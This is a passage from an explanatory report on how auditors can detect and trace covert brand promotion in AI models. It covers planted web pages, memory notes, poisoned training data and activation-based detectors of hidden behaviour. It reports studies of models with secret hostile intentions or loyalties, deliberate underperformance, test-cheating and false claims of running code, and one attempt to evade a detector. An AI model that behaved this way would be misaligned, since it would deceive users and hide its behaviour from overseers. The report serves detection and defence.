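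Since the two methods make different errors, an auditor could combine them. None of the studies described here tests such a combination, so what follows is a proposal. The auditor would first calculate the likelihood ratio from the count, as before, and then run the detector on each answer that names the target brand. Each result would multiply the ratio by

P(detector's result | planted mention) / P(detector's result | innocent mention)

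Suppose the detector flags 30% of planted mentions and 10% of innocent ones. A flagged mention multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3, and an unflagged one multiplies it by 70/90, or 0.78. With the hypothetical rates from the start (2% for an injected model and 0.1% for a clean one), three mentions in a hundred answers had a ratio of 1,240, which gave a 55% probability of injection at prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

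| Mentions flagged, out of three | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 | 37% |
| 1 | 2,250 | 69% |
| 2 | 8,700 | 90% |
| 3 | 33,500 | 97% |

Three natural-sounding mentions are thus still fairly strong evidence, because the evidence comes mostly from the repetition. The calculation assumes that the detector's results are independent. It also needs the false-alarm rate for innocent answers that name a brand in passing. Using the rate over all answers would count the rarity of a mention twice, because many of those answers name no brand. Nobody seems to have measured the right rate for unrelated questions, and existing detectors were trained mostly on commercial ones.

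An auditor with a reference model could avoid assuming these rates by scoring both models' answers. Each answer would get 0 points if it doesn't name the target brand, and 1 point plus the detector's score (between 0 and 1) if it does. The auditor would then compare the two models' points with the same label-swapping test used for ordinary counts. Points for the control brands would show whether the suspect model writes more enthusiastically about everything.

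## Tracing a suspicious pattern to its source

In the earlier example, 16 fresh prompts drew the invoicing service's name only from the suspect model and 2 only from the reference. This is good evidence that the two models differ, but the cause could be a planted web page, a saved note, an operator's instruction, poisoned training data or an accident. To narrow it down, the auditor changes one part of the system at a time and checks when the extra mentions go away. Nobody appears to have run the whole sequence below on a deployed assistant, so its predictions are inferred from how these systems work and from separate experiments.

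### Six checks from outside

Each check compares two new sets of answers to the same unrelated prompts, one with the change and one without. The auditor needs a new set without the change because a prompt that produced the name once may not produce it again. Repeating only the 16 prompts that produced the name, with the change in place, would save money but could make a useless change look effective. If each prompt has an even chance of producing the name on any run, about eight will fail to do so even if the change has no effect. The auditor can compare the two full sets with the McNemar test.

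The simplest change is to use a new account with no saved memories, set to the same language and location. If the mentions stop, the cause is probably a note or setting in the original account. Copying the saved notes across one at a time would show which one brings the mentions back. The freelancer may have asked for that note herself.

Next, the auditor switches off web search. If the assistant named a brand only because of pages it had just read, the brand should disappear from its answers. In Paeng's experiment, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku sometimes recommended the little-known Edifier earbuds when given the unaltered documents, but neither did in 100 trials without documents. Monaco and colleagues found that popular brands, by contrast, kept their advantage when search was off.

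If the service doesn't let users turn search on or off, the auditor can look for the brand name in the pages the service retrieved. According to Monaco and colleagues, when Gemini searched, about 14% of the brand names in its answers appeared in none of the retrieved pages, so those names presumably came from the model. The auditor has to search the full text of every page, because a brand's name may appear only on other sites. This was true of 36% of the mentions the researchers checked across the study's three systems, and looking only for the brand's own site among the citations would miss them.

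For the third check, the auditor sends the same questions directly to the model through the developer's API, without the service's system prompt. The auditor should include the same retrieved pages, so that their absence can't explain a change in the answers. If the mentions stop, the cause is probably either the operator's instructions or software that edits the finished answer.

In the fourth check, the auditor removes the retrieved pages one by one. In the fifth, the auditor keeps the pages but replaces the brand name on them with an invented one. Suppose the answer about Lisbon draws on a travel blog that mentions the invoicing service. If the answers now contain the invented name about as often as they did the real one, the mention came from the page. If they still name the real service, which no page now mentions, the name must come from somewhere else.

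A name-swap test has to replace more than the product's name. Monaco and colleagues also replaced the names of technologies, product codes and web addresses, and the product's name alone accounted for about a third of the page's drop in rank. With every name removed, the models still guessed the original brand from the remaining text 38% of the time, although this was unrelated to how much the real names helped.

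Comparing the model with an earlier version can show whether the excess brand mentions began with new training. If they are absent from the earlier version, poisoned data could explain the difference, but so could a faulty reward like the one behind OpenAI's goblins.

The table gives the expected effect of each change on the mentions.

| Cause | Fresh account | Search off | Bare model, same pages | Suspect page removed | Invented name on the page | Earlier version |
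|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted web page | Continue | Stop | Continue | Stop | Invented name appears instead | Continue |
| Memory note | Stop | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Operator's system prompt | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Software that edits the answer | Continue | Continue | Stop | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Poisoned training data | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop, if it predates the poisoning |
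| Popularity bias | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue, if the brand was already popular |
| Faulty reward signal | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue | Stop, if it predates the reward |

These checks can't distinguish a system prompt from editing software, or poisoned data from a faulty reward. For the first pair, the auditor could give the bare model a plausible promotional instruction and see whether the pattern reappears, but a match would only show that such an instruction could be the cause. Distinguishing the second pair requires the developer's training records. Popularity bias also looks much like poisoned data in these checks, and the control brands are a better way to tell those two apart.

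### Removing documents one at a time

Researchers call the fourth check context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines it as scoring each part of the supplied text (a "source") by how much it contributed to a statement in the answer. A source can be a page, a paragraph or a single sentence. The paper distinguishes sources that caused a statement from sources that merely support it. The citations an assistant displays are often the supporting kind, so they may omit the page that introduced the brand.

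The most direct score is the difference that removing one source makes, called leave-one-out:

effect of a page = P(brand named | all pages) − P(brand named | all pages except that one)

Suppose an assistant retrieves three pages for the question about Lisbon: a tram guide, a travel blog with a planted sentence about the invoicing service, and another site's copy of that blog. The table gives hypothetical probabilities that the assistant mentions the service for every combination of these pages.

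| Pages the model receives | Chance that the answer names the service |
|---|---|
| All three | 60% |
| Blog and copy | 60% |
| Tram guide and copy | 55% |
| Tram guide and blog | 55% |
| Blog only | 55% |
| Copy only | 55% |
| Tram guide only | 1% |
| None | 1% |

Leave-one-out correctly gives the tram guide a score of 0, but it gives the blog and its copy only 5 points each, even though removing both together lowers the chance by 59 points. An auditor who used only leave-one-out might conclude that no page was responsible and start to suspect the model's weights.

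A fairer way to score a page is to compare every pair of combinations that differ only in whether they include it, then average the differences. For the blog, the differences are 5, 5, 54 and 54 points, which average 29.5. The copy gets the same score, and the tram guide still gets 0. Three pages have only eight combinations to test, but twenty pages would have more than a million.

*ContextCite* therefore samples random combinations of sources. For each one, it records the log odds of the original statement, then fits a formula in which each source adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The fitting method sets most of these amounts to zero, because usually only a few sources matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it scored 98 sentences using 32 combinations, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs. The paper also reports that the method consistently identified text planted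 to control an answer.

A formula that adds a fixed amount for each page is an approximation, and it works badly when either of two pages is enough to produce the mention. In the Lisbon example, it predicts a mention 72% of the time with both planted pages, 43% with one and 13% with neither. The true figures are 60%, 55% and 1%. The scores still identify the right pages, so the auditor can confirm the result by removing the top-scoring pages together.

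Several researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for attribution. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, sometimes using a second model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention, the weights it gives earlier words as it produces each new one. The same paper also attributes answers to sentences in the reasoning that some models write before they reply. This could help if a model first reasons that a traveller will need to track her spending and only then mentions an invoicing service.

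An outside auditor usually can't see a commercial model's probabilities and has to estimate them from repeated answers. Detecting a drop in a brand's mention rate from 60% to 55% would take about 1,500 answers with each set of pages, whereas about ten would be enough to detect a drop from 60% to 1%. This is another reason to remove suspicious pages in groups, which can produce a larger drop than removing them one at a time.

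Removing a page can also change the whole answer. Without the blog, the assistant might write about museums and never mention receipts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid comparing two different answers by holding the earlier words fixed and measuring only the probability of the statement being traced. But if those earlier words are "You can store your tram receipts in", the model will probably name some product regardless of what it has read. The score would then miss the page's main effect, which was to make the model mention receipts.

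The auditor should also replace a page instead of deleting it, so that the amount of text stays similar. One of Paeng's replacements for the altered Edifier document was a set of ordinary Edifier reviews about three times as long. The rates for Opus and Sonnet rose slightly, by amounts that could be chance, so the length of the planted document is unlikely to explain why those models dropped the brand. When a planted page makes a model drop a brand, removing the page makes the brand appear more often, and an auditor looking only for a fall would misread the result.

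### Finding planted text in a large collection

A company that runs its own search over a document collection can examine documents beyond those used for one answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes itself as the first work to trace poisoned texts this way. A user reports a wrong answer through a feedback button, and the system searches the collection for the texts that caused it.

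Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who Taught the Lie?* that this earlier system fails when an attacker disguises the connection between the planted text and the answer. Their system, RAGOrigin, starts from a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the head of OpenAI. It sorts the collection by similarity to the question and gives the model the five closest texts, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half of the groups tried so far do not produce the wrong answer. Going past the first five matters because planted texts ranked sixth to tenth would move up once someone removed the ones above them. An auditor who deletes one page from a live search could have the same problem.

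RAGOrigin then scores each text in these groups on three measures: its similarity to the question in the search system, how well it helps a language model predict the question, and how well it helps the model predict the wrong answer. It puts the measures on a common scale and averages them:

responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) / 3

RAGOrigin clusters the texts into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. They report high accuracy and few false alarms against 15 kinds of attack, including three they designed to evade RAGOrigin.

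That result assumes that poisoning caused the reported answer. The clustering always produces a group with higher responsibility, even if no text is poisoned. If the recommendation of the invoicing service were genuine, this group would probably contain honest reviews, since they match the question and lead the model to name the service. High responsibility therefore means that a text influenced the answer, but someone still has to find out how the text got into the data.

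RAGOrigin also needs a known wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a system that looks for the attacker's answer and the attack together. TRACE finds influential words that recur across the retrieved documents, then checks whether they affect the model's output. The paper reports strong detection with six models on three sets of questions. TRACE could reveal a promoted brand that nobody had suspected if several retrieved pages mentioned it. It would probably have more trouble finding a brand planted once in one travel article, as in Kriplani's experiment.

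### When causes combine

A memory note and a planted web page can mask each other's effects, as the blog and its copy did. If either is enough to produce the mention, using a fresh account or switching off search changes little unless the auditor does both. Testing all four combinations of memory and search, each on or off, shows whether their effects overlap.

A check can also remove one cause while another continues. Suppose the service appears in answers to 18 of 400 prompts before a change and 9 afterwards, and none of the 9 were among the 18. The p-value is 0.12, so the auditor can't rule out chance, but the change may well have removed half of the mentions. It would be a mistake to record this as "no effect" and dismiss the cause.

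Causes can also act in sequence. A preference in the weights can make a model search for the invoicing service by name, as GPT-5.5 often does with popular brands. Removing the pages it finds might then stop the mentions, even though the preference prompted the search. The auditor could check the search queries for the brand, but of the three systems Monaco and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.5's interface returned its successive searches in order. The auditor could also search with a query that omits the brand and give the resulting pages to the bare model.

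### Inspecting or retraining the model

The outside checks are weakest when the cause is in the model's weights. Four recent methods could help there, although none of the studies tested a model that promoted a brand. Three require access to the suspect model's weights, which usually means an open model or the developer's cooperation. The fourth needs only the suspect model's answers and a separate open model.

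Two of the methods compare activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the differences between the two sets of activations at the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. For example, after they added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes, the model answered a request for a joke with baking instructions.

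The researchers gave this evidence to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six concealed a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The agent identified the broad aim for 91% of them after asking at most five questions. Without the activation evidence, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with fifty questions. The agent with the evidence got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

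The trace faded when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. When half the data was ordinary text, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the core topic. In the Gibble experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues used about 200 ordinary examples for each advert. The mixtures aren't strictly comparable, but this method would probably find little trace of a promotion planted at that ratio.

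In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for prompts on which a suspect model behaves strangely. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns how the suspect usually behaves, but not what it does in rare situations missing from those prompts. Large differences between the two models on new prompts may therefore come from hidden behaviour.

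In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts. The groups about Harry Potter in general and about obsession with a fictional series both showed unusually large differences, although neither matched the trigger exactly. This suggests that an auditor who doesn't know which brand to look for might still find a promotion for the invoicing service by noticing large differences on questions about getting paid. Unrelated queries miss promotion that is confined to one topic in this way.

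But the 10,000 imitation prompts must not contain many questions about getting paid, or the clean model would learn the promotion too. For the same reason, Haselhorst and colleagues exclude behaviour that isn't limited to narrow conditions. Their method would suit a promotion confined to such conditions better than one that also appears in answers to unrelated queries, such as requests for soup recipes.

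They tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. This damaged the hidden behaviour, which they take as evidence that evading the method has a serious drawback. An advertiser might accept that damage, though. In one version, the behaviour still appeared on 48% of the prompts meant to trigger it, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518. An advert that works half the time could still be profitable, and an auditor with limited time might not check the group ranked 31st.

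If the auditor already suspects a behaviour, retraining offers another test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the suspect on a few hundred blatant examples of that behaviour, but update only a random 3–25% of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it openly with this limited training, whereas a clean model should need more. They divide the behaviour's score after limited training by its score when all the trainable parameters can change:

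recovered elicitability = score with limited training / score with full training

The researchers planted behaviours such as flattery and leaving out warnings in five models. The method separated all five from their clean controls, which ten prompt-based attacks had failed to do. It also separated seven models planted by another team from the clean original, although the researchers had first selected those whose behaviour was clear. Some behaviours had developed without anyone planting them. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trainable, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find.

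To test the invoicing service, an auditor could write training examples that mention it in answers about soup and travel, along with matching examples for several equally famous companies. If the suspect model learned to promote the service much faster than the other companies, that would be grounds for suspicion. The comparison is needed because a model might learn to promote any familiar brand more easily than an obscure one. Kane and colleagues did not test this.

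Amram's method scores ordinary answers instead. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, uses a base model, one that has been through pre-training but not the later training that makes it an assistant. The base model calculates how likely an answer would be after each of two descriptions of the assistant that wrote it. For an answer x, the evidence for description A over description B is

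log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

Adding this up over many answers works like multiplying likelihood ratios. In the main test, one assistant had a system prompt that gave it a secret wish to harm the user but told it to act helpfully. The other had no such prompt. Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious. On sets of 30 of the remaining answers, the method reached an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen set from the secretly hostile assistant scored higher than one from the ordinary assistant 94% of the time. GPT-4.1, used to classify each answer by its prompt, scored 0.48, about the same as guessing.

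The test closest to brand promotion used assistants told to love owls, eagles or trains. Even without the answers that mentioned animals or trains, the base model could separate owl lovers from train lovers with an AUC of 0.96, and owl lovers from eagle lovers with an AUC of 0.82. A preference for a brand might therefore be detectable in answers that never name it. But when Amram also told the assistants not to mention their favourite animal, the base model could no longer separate owl lovers from eagle lovers in text. Preferences for two rival invoicing services might be equally hard to tell apart.

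The auditor also needs specific descriptions to compare. The general description "a hidden intention" perfectly separated the owl lover from the ordinary assistant, even though the owl prompt contained no secret. It seems to have detected the presence of a system prompt, so a harmless instruction about tone could also trigger it.

The table compares what the four studies found.

| Method | Hidden behaviours tested | Detection | False alarms |
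|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | False facts, harmful advice, secret words, love of cats | Broad aim identified for 91% of 33 models | The 91% includes only altered models |
| Activation matching | Backdoors, censorship, deliberate underperformance, cheating on tests | Clear signal in 10 of 12 models, weaker in the two tested for censorship | The usual threshold flags roughly 5% of ordinary prompt groups |
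| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Flattery, omitted warnings, emotional distress, false claims about running code and others | All 12 planted models separated from clean ones | Not established, according to the researchers |
| Base-model scoring | Secret wishes to harm or befriend, love of owls, eagles or trains | AUC of 0.94 for secret harm, from 30 answers | Depends on a threshold that the auditor has to calibrate |

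The 5% threshold for activation matching would flag about 26 of 518 prompt groups in a clean model. Because the method ranks groups, one always comes first, and a person has to judge whether its high rank means anything.

Most of the evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than a real promotion. The censorship results, which came from models that companies had released, support this concern because they were weaker than the results for any planted backdoor. Amram also cites a closer case, in which Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned a model to have a narrow secret loyalty, and audits that relied on its outputs largely failed. Base-model scoring also uses only outputs, and Amram set the hidden intentions mainly through system prompts, so its success may not carry over to a loyalty trained into the weights.

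### Evidence of intent and payment

If a paid blogger and an unpaid admirer publish the same sentence about the invoicing service, a model given either page will produce the same answers, so collecting more answers can't show whether the sentence was paid for. Inspecting the weights has the same limitation. In the censorship tests, Haselhorst and colleagues could link the unusual behaviour to training done after the base model, but they say this comparison can't establish that anyone installed it on purpose.

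The retrieved pages can provide some evidence of intent. A hidden instruction to recommend a brand is hard to explain as an accident, and so are a dozen supposedly independent reviews with the same invented customers. Neither shows who was responsible, since a rival might have planted the text. The sites' ownership records and editing histories, and the accounts that posted the text, would be better evidence of that.

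If the cause is in the weights, the best place to look is the developer's training records, which could show which examples mention the service, when they were added and who supplied them. Fifty similar adverts from one contractor would suggest that someone planted them, while thousands of ordinary articles from different sites would be consistent with the service simply being popular. The developer could also compare reward scores for answers with and without the name, as OpenAI did when it investigated its models' frequent mentions of goblins. If the reward consistently favoured the name, that would explain the excess mentions without any poisoned examples, but the developer would still need to find out why the reward favoured it.

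Logs can settle some questions that outside checks leave open. The operator's records of its system prompt would show whether it told the model to promote the service and when that instruction appeared. Comparing each answer before and after editing would show whether software inserted the name. For a memory note, the useful records are when the assistant saved it and which link or message it came from. If the freelancer had just clicked a summary button on the invoicing company's website, the text in the link would be strong evidence that the company, or whoever built the button, wanted the assistant to remember the company.

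Proving payment requires evidence such as contracts, invoices or messages between the parties, which is more likely to come from a regulator, a court case or an insider than from an outside auditor. Promotion can be deliberate even without such evidence, as the apparently unpaid Raycast tips on GitHub showed. A contract alone also doesn't prove that a particular mention was paid for. The invoicing service might have paid the operator for clearly labelled adverts while an unrelated fault put its name in the soup recipe. The auditor would still need a log, page or training file that connects the payment to the unlabelled mention.
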